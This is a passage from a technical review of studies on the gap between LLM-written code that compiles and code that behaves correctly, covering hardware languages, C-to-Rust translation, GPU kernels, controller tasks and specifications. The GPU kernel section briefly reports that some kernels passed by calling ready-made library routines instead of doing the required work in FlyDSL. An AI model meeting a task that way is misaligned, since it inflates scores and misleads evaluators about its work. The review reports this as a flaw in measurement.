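In *MultiAIGCD*, Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025) built a dataset for training detectors of AI-written code and ran programs by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Python, Java and Go. The 800 problems come from CodeNet, the IBM collection that PROBE also uses. Wrong output was the most common failure in all three languages. Models made more compilation errors in Go than in Java, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder made the most. Demirok and colleagues tested the programs only on the examples in the problem descriptions, so some that passed may also be wrong.

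### Hardware description languages

Engineers use hardware description languages to specify circuits. *CPPL* (Yin, Wang et al., 2026) tested six models from early 2026 on designing the same 29 circuits in two such languages, the widely used SystemVerilog and CIRCT IR, an intermediate format that hardware compilers use internally. CIRCT IR has strict rules about operations and signal widths, its syntax is still changing, and few examples are public. Each model made ten attempts at each circuit. The compile rate here is the pass@1 score for syntax.

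| Model | SystemVerilog: compile | SystemVerilog: pass | CIRCT IR: compile | CIRCT IR: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 72.5% | 66.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 95.7% | 67.5% | 42.5% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 55.4% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.5% | 70.4% | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 91.8% | 67.9% | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 68.9% | 54.3% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
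| Average | 84.3% | 64.7% | 32.9% | 24.9% |

The average gap is about 20 percentage points in SystemVerilog and 8 in CIRCT IR, although the average pass rate is 40 points lower in CIRCT IR. Of the designs that compiled, 23% failed their tests in SystemVerilog and 24% in CIRCT IR. CIRCT IR, the stricter format, again seems to have removed good designs along with bad ones.

The figures for single models are rough because they are based on only 29 circuits. Yin and colleagues also capped each answer, including any reasoning, at 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some answers short and lowered the compile rates.

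In their own system, the model writes the circuit in a simple format based on JSON, a common way of laying out data. A compiler works out the signal widths, reports errors for the model to correct, and translates the result into CIRCT IR and then Verilog. All the designs produced this way were valid. When Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote CIRCT IR directly, 9.3% of its designs were valid and 8.2% passed the tests. With the new system, 76.8% passed, and the gap between valid designs and those that passed grew from about 1 point to about 23.

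### Translation into Rust

Many organisations want to move old C code to Rust, whose compiler rules out several kinds of memory error. Testers can check the translation against the C program, since both should give the same outputs.

*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, to translate C solutions to 104 contest problems. The system repairs each translation repeatedly, using compiler messages and test results. On average, 95.5% of the final programs compiled and 81.1% matched the C program's outputs on the tests, a gap of 14.4 percentage points. Without repair, a single attempt would probably have a much lower compile rate. Repair quickly removed syntax errors, but ownership errors required deeper changes, and wrong behaviour remained the main obstacle.

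In one example, a strict compiler catches an error that matters. A program reads words in a loop and keeps a reference to each word, which records where the word is stored. That storage is freed at the end of each pass through the loop, so the references no longer point to valid data. Rust's compiler rejects the program. A C program that kept such addresses instead of copying the words would normally compile, and might later print nonsense.

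Newer models do well on this kind of translation. In *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026), 77.2% of Qwen3.5-Plus's programs passed every test, compared with 83.9% of MiniMax-M2.5's and 84.4% of GLM-5's. These figures do not distinguish programs that failed to compile from those that ran but gave wrong outputs. Models small enough to run on local hardware still have trouble with the language itself. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on twelve language pairs and found that most of the general-purpose ones struggled with the target language's syntax.

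More can go wrong in larger programs even after the build succeeds. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes translations of entire interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. The finished Rust versions passed between 62% and 92% of tests that the translation system had not been given.

Published success rates for translation may also be too high. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran the released translations from eleven systems and the original C programs on newly generated inputs and compared every output. All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Of these, 86 had passed the systems' own checks, and in 81 cases the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the fault. Stronger checks would lower the behavioural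 pass rate without changing the compile rate, so the true gap is probably wider than reported.

### Whether stricter languages have smaller gaps

In PROBE, the average gap differs by language. Subtracting the share of right outputs from the compile rate gives 52 points for Python, 46 for Java, 45 for C, 42 for C++ and 38 for Rust. The true gaps are larger because partly correct programs earn credit here. It is unclear from these figures how much of the difference between Python and Rust comes from filtering by the compiler.

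The six models' average compile rate falls from almost 100% in Python to 77% in Rust. If Rust's compiler had rejected only programs that would have failed anyway, the share of programs with correct output would have stayed at about 48%. If it had rejected working and faulty programs at the same rate, the share would have dropped to about 37%. The actual share is 39%, so the compiler was only weakly selective. Even this may overstate its selectivity, since the Rust programs that compiled probably came from an easier set of problems.

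GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the six, had little trouble with Rust's rules, and its gap hardly varied between languages, at 30 points in Python and 27 in Rust. Once its programs compiled, 70% of their outputs were right in Python, Java, C++ and C, and 71% in Rust.

PROBE also includes runs in which models had two chances to correct their programs after seeing error messages. In Rust, compilation failures fell by 8 points, right outputs rose by 7 and wrong outputs rose by 3. This suggests that many of the programs the compiler rejected were otherwise sound, because repairing mostly bad programs should have produced mainly wrong outputs. The evidence is indirect, because the models were also told when a program had crashed, run too slowly or failed a test, and some of the improvement came from fixing those problems.

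Another way to separate strictness from familiarity is to keep the language fixed. *From Prompts to Performance* (Bantel, Strack and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on writing parallel C++ programs, which split work between many processor cores. The compiler and type rules were the same, but the programs used different frameworks. All three models did well with OpenMP, which is widely used. With HPX, a more specialised framework, far fewer programs were right at the first attempt. HPX is also harder to use, so familiarity is not the only difference.

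Many of the HPX programs used outdated names, which a compiler rejects. Others mishandled futures, HPX's placeholders for results that are still being computed, often because the call that waits for the result was missing or in the wrong place. Across the frameworks, some programs shared arrays incorrectly between parallel tasks, which caused crashes or silently corrupted data. A model that is weak in a framework can therefore write programs that compile and run but give wrong results, as well as programs that fail to compile.

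## How the gap differs between models

Stronger models write more programs that compile, as GPT-4.1-mini's results in Rust suggested, and more programs that behave correctly. Because both rates rise, the gap between them does not necessarily narrow.

### Eight models on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues ran eight models on CycleBench's 301 controller tasks in September 2026. The table gives the single-attempt results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

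| Model | Compile rate | Behavioural pass rate | Gap (points) | Tasks with no compiled program | Programs that compile and then fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.68% | 84.39% | 12.29 | 10 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.70% | 82.72% | 7.97 | 28 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.04% | 79.73% | 9.30 | 33 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.04% | 78.07% | 10.96 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 84.39% | 72.76% | 11.63 | 47 | 35 |
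| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.40% | 71.10% | 9.30 | 59 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.07% | 69.77% | 10.30 | 60 | 31 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.10% | 58.47% | 10.63 | 93 | 32 |

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025. The other five came out in 2026 and were fairly recent when they were tested, but all eight are now behind the best models.

Across the eight models, compile rates differ by up to 28 points and pass rates by up to 26, but each model's gap is between 7.97 and 12.29 points. The correlation between compile rate and gap is only 0.09.

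OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 about two years apart. GPT-5.5 passed 35 more tasks than GPT-4o. It had 37 fewer tasks with no compiled program and two more programs that compiled and then failed, so the net improvement came entirely from getting more programs to compile. GPT-5.5 may still have stopped making many of GPT-4o's mistakes, because some of its wrong programs could be for hard tasks on which GPT-4o's programs never compiled. This is the selection effect described earlier.

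The mix of failures did change. Programs that compiled and then failed make up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 79% of GPT-5.5's. All 157 such programs from the first five models in the table ran to the end and gave wrong outputs.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each model wrote only one program per task. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 13 fewer programs than GPT-5.5 that compiled and then failed, but chance could produce a difference of that size. The models also ran under different conditions. MiniMax-M2.5 always reasons at length before it answers, while Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.6-27B ran without this reasoning and the other five used default settings. Chen and colleagues treat the differences between individual models as descriptive only.

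### Other recent benchmarks

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of the strongest models. It tested six models, working as agents, on writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI systems on graphics processors. The tasks cover 30 operations from Alibaba's servers, each tested at 3 to 56 input sizes. The agents had to use FlyDSL, a language almost absent from their training data. A kernel passes at a given size if its outputs match a reference program's, within a small tolerance, on five sets of random inputs. The rates below are averages over the 30 operations.

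| Model | Compile rate | Behavioural pass rate | Gap (points) | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.6% | 92.0% | 7.6 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 91.1% | 8.9 | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.1% | 84.8% | 12.3 | 12.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.5% | 81.5% | 10.0 | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.0% | 62.3% | 18.7 | 23.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.9% | 46.2% | 14.7 | 24.1% |

Here the two strongest models have the narrowest gaps, and fewer of their compiled kernels fail. One likely reason is that the agents could read the reference program and run their own tests before submitting. A capable agent could find and correct a wrong value, which models in CycleBench could not do because they had only one attempt.

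Wrong values were still the most common problem once a kernel compiled. Of the six models' 683 failed attempts, 365 produced no compiled kernel, and GLM-5.1 accounted for 232 of those. Among the other 318, 257 returned wrong values, 26 ran out of time, 11 crashed, and 24 returned the right values too slowly. All six models passed every test for nine of the 30 operations, but only 22% of attempts succeeded on the hardest operation, which combines low-precision arithmetic with a second operation.

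The pass rates understate how far the weaker models trail at writing FlyDSL kernels, because some kernels produced the right values by calling ready-made library routines instead of doing the work in FlyDSL. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the tests, but its kernels spent only 43.8% of their running time in FlyDSL code, compared with 78.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A model that solves few tasks can also have a high compile rate. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) covers AgentScript, a language that is used to build chatbots on Salesforce's business software and is absent from public collections of code. Of its 100 tasks, 30 require a new chatbot, 40 require repairs to one that does not compile, and 30 require improvements to one that compiles but misbehaves. The evaluation software runs each compiled chatbot through test conversations three times, and the chatbot passes if it meets every check in at least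 one run. A stricter rule would leave the gaps between compile rates and pass rates the same or widen them.

| Model | Compile rate | Behavioural pass rate | Gap (points) | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 25% | 13 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 20% | 18 | 47% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 48% | 15% | 33 | 69% |
| GPT-5 mini | 32% | 14% | 18 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21% | 14% | 7 | 33% |

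Gemma-4 31B, a small open model, has the highest compile rate and by far the widest gap. Of its 48 programs that compiled, 33 failed. The choice of tasks may partly explain this. In the 30 improvement tasks, the starting program already compiles, so a model that changes almost nothing returns a program that compiles and still fails.

No model passed any of the 30 tasks that required a new chatbot. Of Claude Opus 4.8's 25 passes, 16 were improvements and 9 were repairs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the narrowest gap, mainly because so few of its programs compiled. Among those that did compile, its failure rate was about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's.

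### Which failures remain as models improve

The shift from programs that don't run to programs that run but do the wrong thing predates today's chatbots. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues tested a series of Google models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The models had between 244 million and 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model wrote 80 programs per task.

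Even the smallest models wrote valid Python syntax about 80% of the time. Syntax errors and crashes became much rarer as the models grew, while wrong answers declined more slowly. More than 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but failed a test. Only about 17% of its programs passed, so at least half of all its programs ran but gave a wrong answer.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey with its own experiment on HumanEval, found that larger models tend to make fewer syntax errors. The largest version of CodeGen-Mono, a model for Python, had a syntax error rate of 6%. *Dr. Boot* (2025) trained three models to repair their own code, and wrong output was by far the most common error for all three on MBPP.

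*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) tested nine open models in 12 languages on 2,707 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Compile errors were the most common failure for every model and made up 63.25% of the submissions that LeetCode did not accept. This seems to contradict the earlier work, but the direction of change agrees with it, since the stronger models had a smaller share of compile errors and relatively more wrong answers and crashes.

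A majority of compile errors can go together with a wide gap. The study counts 325,343 attempts, of which LeetCode accepted 38,761, or about 12%. If the 63.25% applies to all the rest, about 56% of attempts failed to compile and at most 44% compiled. The gap would then be up to 32 points, far wider than in CycleBench. (The number of attempts is larger than 2,707 problems, 12 languages and nine models allow, so some combinations must appear more than once.)

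These results are weak evidence about the most capable models. All nine models tested date from 2024 and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The best, Yi-Coder-9B-Chat, averaged 23.6%, and the weakest scored 0.7%. Arefin ran them on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision, so the larger ones probably ran in a compressed form, which can reduce accuracy.

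The way the study collected code could also have added compile errors. Models often surround a program with explanations, so Arefin's software kept only the marked code block from each answer and submitted that to LeetCode. If a model put its import lines in one block and its function in another, and the software kept only the function, the code would fail to compile even though the two blocks worked together. An answer that ends before the closing mark could cause a similar failure. Arefin doesn't report how many such cases there were, so their effect is unclear.

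Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, reach the opposite result, that about 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors. The figure comes from five models with about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024 and tested on the short Python problems of HumanEval and MBPP, though they present it as typical of modern code models. They counted a failure as logical if the program ran but its output did not match the test. The share ranged from 62.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval to 90.6% for Magicoder on MBPP.

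One study found mostly compile errors and the other mostly wrong answers. Programming language is a more likely reason than progress in the newest models, which cannot explain the difference because both studies used small, older models. Only about 6% of the problem-language combinations in Arefin's study used Python, and many of the other languages have stricter compilers. LeetCode also requires each solution to fit a fixed template. In one of Voronkova and colleagues' Python experiments, 92.0% of CodeLlama-7B's programs for HumanEval had valid syntax, but only 25.9% passed the tests.

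Voronkova and colleagues' results also show how both kinds of failure change with a model's strength. On HumanEval, about 51% of the programs from StarCoder2-7B ran and gave wrong answers, and 20% had other errors. For Magicoder, the strongest of the five models, the figures were about 29% and 6%. Wrong answers fell by almost half, but other errors fell by more than two-thirds, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the failures. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was an exception to this pattern, with the second-highest pass rate on HumanEval but the lowest share of logical errors.

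Stronger models still make some compile errors. Nogueira and colleagues found missing imports even in C++ programs by GPT-4.1-mini. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), which used contest problems, wrong answers were the most common failure for almost every model, but two capable models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had unusually many compile errors. Some responses counted as compile errors contained no code, so a high compile-error rate can reflect missing code as well as poor knowledge of a language.

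### Reasoning and specialised models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 open models on the same recent contest problems in 12 languages, with ten runs each. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B have an adjustable level of reasoning, so different levels can be compared with everything else unchanged. Qwen3-235B has one version that reasons first (Thinking) and another that answers directly (Instruct).

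| Model and setting | Python | TypeScript | Rust | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 56.0% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 71.1% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 46.2% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 63.6% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct | 43.8% | 19.5% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking | 74.0% | 62.5% | 47.7% | 64.0% |

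More reasoning raised the average pass rate by about 15 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 17 for GPT-OSS-20B and 27 for Qwen3-235B. The Qwen3 comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well because the two versions were also trained differently.

These are only pass rates, so they do not show whether reasoning narrows the gap. Comparing languages offers a partial clue because the problems are the same in each. A model that does worse in Rust than in Python is having trouble with Rust or with the form of the answer, not with the problem itself. For Qwen3-235B, reasoning cut the difference between Python and TypeScript from 24 points to 12, but widened the difference between Python and Rust from 4 points to 26. Much of the model's gain in problem solving did not carry over to working Rust programs.

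Ivanova and colleagues also found that wrong answers were the most common type of failure, that simple syntax errors almost vanished in models above 30 billion parameters, and that reasoning models more often wrote programs that ran out of time. A program that is too slow also compiles and then fails, so reasoning can replace one type of failure in the gap with another.

Across models, longer output is not a sign of better code. In the kernel study, GPT-5.5 wrote 1.19 million tokens and got 26 of the 30 operations fully right, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 6.56 million and got 18 right.

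The evidence on models with extra training in code is mixed. Ivanova and colleagues tested a general and a code-specialised version of Qwen3-30B, neither of which reasons before answering. The specialised version did slightly worse in Python (36.6% against 38.9%) and C++ (31.1% against 35.6%) but better in JavaScript (28.4% against 20.8%) and TypeScript (28.0% against 18.2%), where the general model was weaker.

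In PROBE, the study of five established languages, Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by the general version of Qwen2.5 14B failed to compile noticeably more often than those written by its code-specialised counterpart. This fits the idea that extra training on code helps models follow the rules of a language, though the comparison covers only one pair of older models. Qwen3-Coder-Next's low score in CycleBench is not evidence against specialisation, because the benchmark does not include a general version of the same model.

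### Comparing model families

Differences between benchmarks are often larger than differences between models. In the four studies covered so far that include GPT-5.5, its conditional failure rate is 8.9% for GPU kernels, 12.7% in CycleBench, 37.3% in PLCWorld's simulated factory and 47% in AgentScript. The eight models in CycleBench range only from 8.8% to 15.4%. A comparison of one model's result on kernels with another's on chatbots would therefore mostly reflect the difference between the tasks.

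How much a model family appears to improve can depend on the benchmark. GPT-4o's conditional failure rate is only about one point higher than GPT-5.5's in CycleBench, but more than twice as high in PLCWorld. The gap therefore does not always stay nearly constant in newer models, as it does in CycleBench.

Some differences are well supported because the models attempted the same tasks under similar conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing kernels that compiled and at writing kernels that were correct. GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort did about as well in Rust as in Python, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did much worse in Rust than in Python.

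The evidence does not support ranking whole model families by gap. GLM-5.1 had the lowest pass rate in the kernel study, but its successor GLM-5.2 came third of eight in CycleBench. Qwen models range from last place in CycleBench to third in the kernel study. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were less than one point apart on kernels, and Claude Opus 4.8's five-task lead over GPT-5.5 in AgentScript is too small to show which is better. Claude models have the narrowest gap in all three recent comparisons above, but Claude Sonnet 5's gap is narrow mostly because its compile rate is low.

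## What is wrong with programs that run, and why

Unlike a compiler error, a wrong output doesn't come with a line number or a description of the fault, so someone has to read the program and work out where it departs from the task. Chen and colleagues did this for 157 CycleBench programs that ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. Five models had written these programs in single attempts. A reviewer compared each one with the task and the reference program and assigned it one main fault.

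| Main fault | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the outputs | 43 | 27.4% |
| Arithmetic or boundary conditions | 35 | 22.3% |
| Timing or the order of calls | 25 | 15.9% |
| Resets, or priority between signals | 15 | 9.6% |
| Stored values lost or overwritten | 14 | 8.9% |
| Detecting when a signal changes | 13 | 8.3% |
| Starting values | 9 | 5.7% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 1.9% |

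A second person labelled 40 of the failures without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 33. Six of the seven disagreements were about whether a fault belonged under output updates or under something more specific. Output updates, the largest category, is therefore the least clearly defined, since most mistakes in a controller program end in a wrong output.

GPT-4o's faulty shift register, in which the new bit filled the whole row, shows how small these faults can be. In outline, the program moved the bits like this, with `D0` as the incoming bit and `Q0` to `Q3` as the row:

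```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The controller runs the lines from top to bottom, so each line after the first copies a bit that the previous line has just changed. The reference program makes the assignments in reverse order, copying `Q2` into `Q3` first and `D0` into `Q0` last, so it reads every old bit before overwriting it. The compiler accepts both versions because every statement is valid in either order.

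A program for a light with a motion sensor also ran its steps in the wrong order. The light was meant to stay on for a while after movement stopped, and the program used a built-in timer for this. It called the timer before giving it the sensor's current reading, so the timer used the reading from the previous scan. When the sensor detected movement in the seventh scan, the light came on in the eighth.

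Errors in timing, resets, stored values, signal changes and starting values account for 76 of the 157 faults. They are common here because a controller program runs repeatedly and has to store information from earlier runs. There are fewer ways to make such mistakes in a function that runs once and returns a result.

### Tasks that every model failed

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on ordinary Python code. Each model wrote one program for each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks. All six models failed 114 of the tasks. Of these, 76 came from the hardest part of BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely on external libraries, and 35 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The other three came from HumanEval and MBPP.

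The researchers read the failed programs for all 114 tasks and found four patterns. The counts add up to more than 114 because some tasks showed more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 | A sales forecast does not allow for trends that change direction |
| Wrong kind of problem | 45 | The program treats a question about nested brackets as a standard exercise on balanced brackets |
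| Wrong format | 42 | The program returns the digits 23 where the task requires "23" in quotation marks |
| Missed edge case | 29 | The program converts the files in a folder but ignores its subfolders |

The study counted any program that failed a test, so some of these programs may have crashed. Still, the patterns mostly describe code that does something sensible but different from what the task required.

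The bracket task, for example, asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid subsequence with at least one pair nested inside another. All six models wrote programs that use the usual technique for balanced brackets, which keeps a list of the brackets still open, and return "true" as soon as one pair appears to be inside another. On the string `[[]`, such a program reaches a closing bracket while two brackets are open and returns "true". The right answer is "false", because nesting needs two closing brackets and the string has only one. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a bias towards familiar problems. The faulty `second_largest` fits the same description, since it correctly returns the second item from the top of a sorted list, which is a more common request.

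### Longer programs

The simplest explanation for behavioural failures is that longer programs have more places to go wrong. Chen and colleagues grouped the CycleBench tasks by the length of the reference program. The rates below combine single attempts by all eight models, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Lines in reference program | Tasks | Compile rate | Behavioural pass rate | Gap (points) | Conditional failure rate |
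|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 | 4.0% |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 | 9.2% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 | 25.1% |
| Over 80 | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 | 33.1% |

The share of tasks with no compiled program triples from 9% in the shortest group to 27% in the longest, while the conditional failure rate rises eightfold.

A rough calculation shows that length alone could produce this rise. Suppose each line of a compiled program has a 0.4% chance of containing a mistake that changes the outputs, whatever the other lines contain. A program of n lines then fails with probability

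1 − 0.996ⁿ

For programs of 10, 30, 60 and 100 lines, plausible typical lengths for the four groups, this gives 4%, 11%, 21% and 33%. The actual rates are 4%, 9%, 25% and 33%. The gap could therefore widen this much even if the longer tasks were no harder per line.

The match doesn't prove that length is the cause. Longer controller programs probably also have more timers and stored values to keep consistent, and Chen and colleagues point out that their groups measure size, not difficulty.

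Evidence from Python also counts against length as a complete explanation. Sharifloo and colleagues measured the complexity of each reference solution by its length, branches, function calls and similar features. On LiveCodeBench, more models failed the tasks with more complex solutions, and a single measure explained up to 32% of the variation. On the other three benchmarks, they found no statistically significant relationship. The hard BigCodeBench solutions have about half the length and half the branches of the LiveCodeBench ones. Yet all six models failed 51% of the BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 20% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

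### Knowing what the program should do

A model may also fail because it does not know exactly what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues tested this with Cangjie, the language with little public code. GPT-5, running as an agent with access to the compiler and documentation, had a gap of about 36 points on tasks that required a whole class. In a second run, the agent also received a correct Python version of each class.

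| Given to the GPT-5 agent | Classes that compile, of 84 | Classes that pass | Gap (points) | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 57 (67.9%) | 27 (32.1%) | 35.8 | 53% |
| Description and Python solution | 55 (65.5%) | 49 (58.3%) | 7.2 | 11% |

Giving GPT-5 the Python solution did not help it write Cangjie that compiled, but 22 more classes passed. GPT-5 could express the right behaviour in Cangjie once it had an exact description of it, so most of the 36-point gap did not come from difficulty with the language.

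A Python solution supplies both an algorithm and every detail of what the class should do. If GPT-5 mainly lacked the algorithm, the result shows a weakness in working out a program from a description, but if it mainly lacked the details, the descriptions may be incomplete. For example, the description of a class that keeps records of books might not say what should happen when someone removes a book that is not there. The class could report an error, return "false" or do nothing. The Python code would show which behavior is intended, and a test might check for it.

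Some descriptions in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark may be incomplete. Their checks show that the tests can catch mistakes, but not that a programmer could work out every tested detail from the description. Giving only the descriptions to experienced Cangjie programmers would be a better check. If the classes they wrote passed the tests, the descriptions contained enough information and GPT-5 failed to use it.

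Some benchmarks describe their tasks incompletely. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many of the hard BigCodeBench tasks leave out details that the tests require. In some cases, models had to choose column names for an output file, and the tests expected different ones. Llama-3.3-70B failed the fewest of the 148 hard tasks, 101 compared with 109 for Claude Sonnet 4, although it failed 32 HumanEval tasks and Claude failed only two. Llama often succeeded by taking the request literally. In one task that involved checking a range of network addresses, Claude skipped the two that networks conventionally reserve. Llama checked all of them, as the request literally said and the tests expected, though a network engineer might well have preferred Claude's version.

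A program can run and still do something unwanted because the model inferred too little from a complete description or because the request was incomplete. The result is the same for the user. A better model may infer more from a complete description, but when a request leaves a choice open, even a perfect programmer has to guess or ask.

When models had one attempt to write Cangjie with only the grammar sheet to help, the Python solutions had a different effect, making programs less likely to compile but more likely to be right if they did. Across the six models, the number of classes that compiled fell from 107 to 72 out of 504 attempts, because the Python code drew models towards Python syntax. The share of compiled classes that failed fell from 40% to 15%, though some of that improvement may be because the tasks that compiled were easier. GPT-5's functions changed in the same way. Without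 the Python solutions, 110 compiled and 5 of those failed, while with them 74 compiled and 1 failed.

### Writing down the intended behaviour

Asking a model to state what a program should do, without writing the program, is a more direct test of whether it has understood the task. In *CODESPECBENCH*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write specifications as short Python functions. A precondition checks whether an input is allowed, and a postcondition checks whether an output is right for its input. For `second_largest`, the precondition might require a list of whole numbers. The postcondition might require the result to be a value in the list with exactly one distinct value larger than it, or "nothing" if the list has fewer than two distinct values. It would reject 9 for [9, 9, 5], because no value in the list is larger than 9.

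The benchmark has 2,494 self-contained problems from LeetCode and 500 tasks based on real issues in large software projects. Each LeetCode problem has about 218 test cases on average. These are valid inputs with correct outputs, forbidden inputs, or wrong outputs from programs that models wrote. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid case and rejects every invalid one.

GPT-5-mini did best on the LeetCode problems, passing 47.0%. Its specifications accepted all the valid cases for 82.0% of problems but rejected all the invalid ones for only 59.7%, so they were more often too loose than too strict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best result on the software projects, at 20.2%. The specifications for these projects were more often too strict. Claude's accepted all the valid behaviour in 37.4% of tasks and rejected all the invalid behaviour in 57.2%.

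The same models are much better at writing programs than specifications. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 71.2% of the LeetCode problems but wrote passing specifications for only 13.1%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on software projects, the figures were 77.2% and 21.0%, though its developer reported the first figure and the conditions may differ. Chen, Dai and colleagues conclude that strong coding performance does not necessarily reflect a deep understanding of what programs are meant to do.

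That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. About half of the errors the team analysed on the LeetCode problems concerned the type or range of the inputs. A solution can ignore forbidden inputs because nobody tests it on them, whereas a specification must reject every one in the test set. Mismatched outputs, which bear more directly on understanding, made up only 22% to 24% of the errors in the two models analysed.

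When a problem has only one right answer, a postcondition can recompute the answer and compare it with the program's output. A model that can write a correct solution therefore already has most of what it needs to write a correct postcondition. Failures to write correct postconditions for these problems suggest that a model can produce a working program without being able to use the same knowledge to write a check.

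The specifications still helped somewhat. Chen, Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write ten solutions to each problem, then used the model's own specifications and test inputs to choose one. The share of correct choices rose from 71.2% to 73.9%.

CycleBench includes a simpler version of this exercise, in which models had to predict the correct outputs for particular inputs. Chen and colleagues had eight models write tests for 24 controller tasks before the models saw any program. In the 138 sets of tests that ran reliably, 84% of the predicted scans matched the reference program, but only 75 sets (54%) had every scan right. A model that predicts the wrong output for a task is likely to misunderstand the task in the same way when it writes the program.

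### Imagining what a program will do

Even a model that understands a task can be wrong about what its own code does. Lee and Huang (2026), in *SolidCoder*, studied systems in which a model checks its program by tracing it line by line in text, without running it. In their example, the task is to rotate a list to the right, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 1, 2]. The program rotated the list to the left instead, returning [2, 3, 1]. The model traced the code, reported that the output matched the expected one, and approved the program.

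They call this the "Mental-Reality Gap" and built SolidCoder to reduce it. Before planning a program, the model lists inputs that might break a naive solution. SolidCoder then runs the finished code on new inputs. Because these inputs have no stored answers, the model writes properties that any right answer must have, such as a sorted list containing the same items as the original. Wrong code can still pass such checks. The faulty rotation above would pass this one, because [2, 3, 1] has the same items as [1, 2, 3].

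The comparison system, CodeSIM, relies on traces in text. On 165 contest problems, SolidCoder raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 72.7% to 77.0%, GPT-OSS-120B's from 87.9% to 92.1% and Grok-4.1-Fast's from 95.2% to 98.2%. Each gain is only five to seven problems, but all three models improved. SolidCoder also used more computation than CodeSIM.

To see which parts mattered, Lee and Huang removed them one at a time and reran GPT-4o on the same problems. Without the step that lists difficult inputs, the pass rate fell from 77.0% to 53.3%. It fell to 69.1% when they replaced running the code with a text-based check. They conclude that overlooked edge cases are the main cause of failure on these problems, and that imagining what the code does instead of running it is a separate, smaller cause.

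The size of the first effect is hard to accept at face value. CodeSIM has no step for listing difficult inputs and doesn't run new tests, yet it passed 72.7%, far more than SolidCoder did without its step for listing difficult inputs. Removing that step must also have disrupted the rest of the system. The drops from removing the five parts one at a time add up to 62.9 points, although the complete system gained only 34.6 points over asking GPT-4o directly. The parts clearly depend on one another, so the separate drops don't measure how common each cause is.

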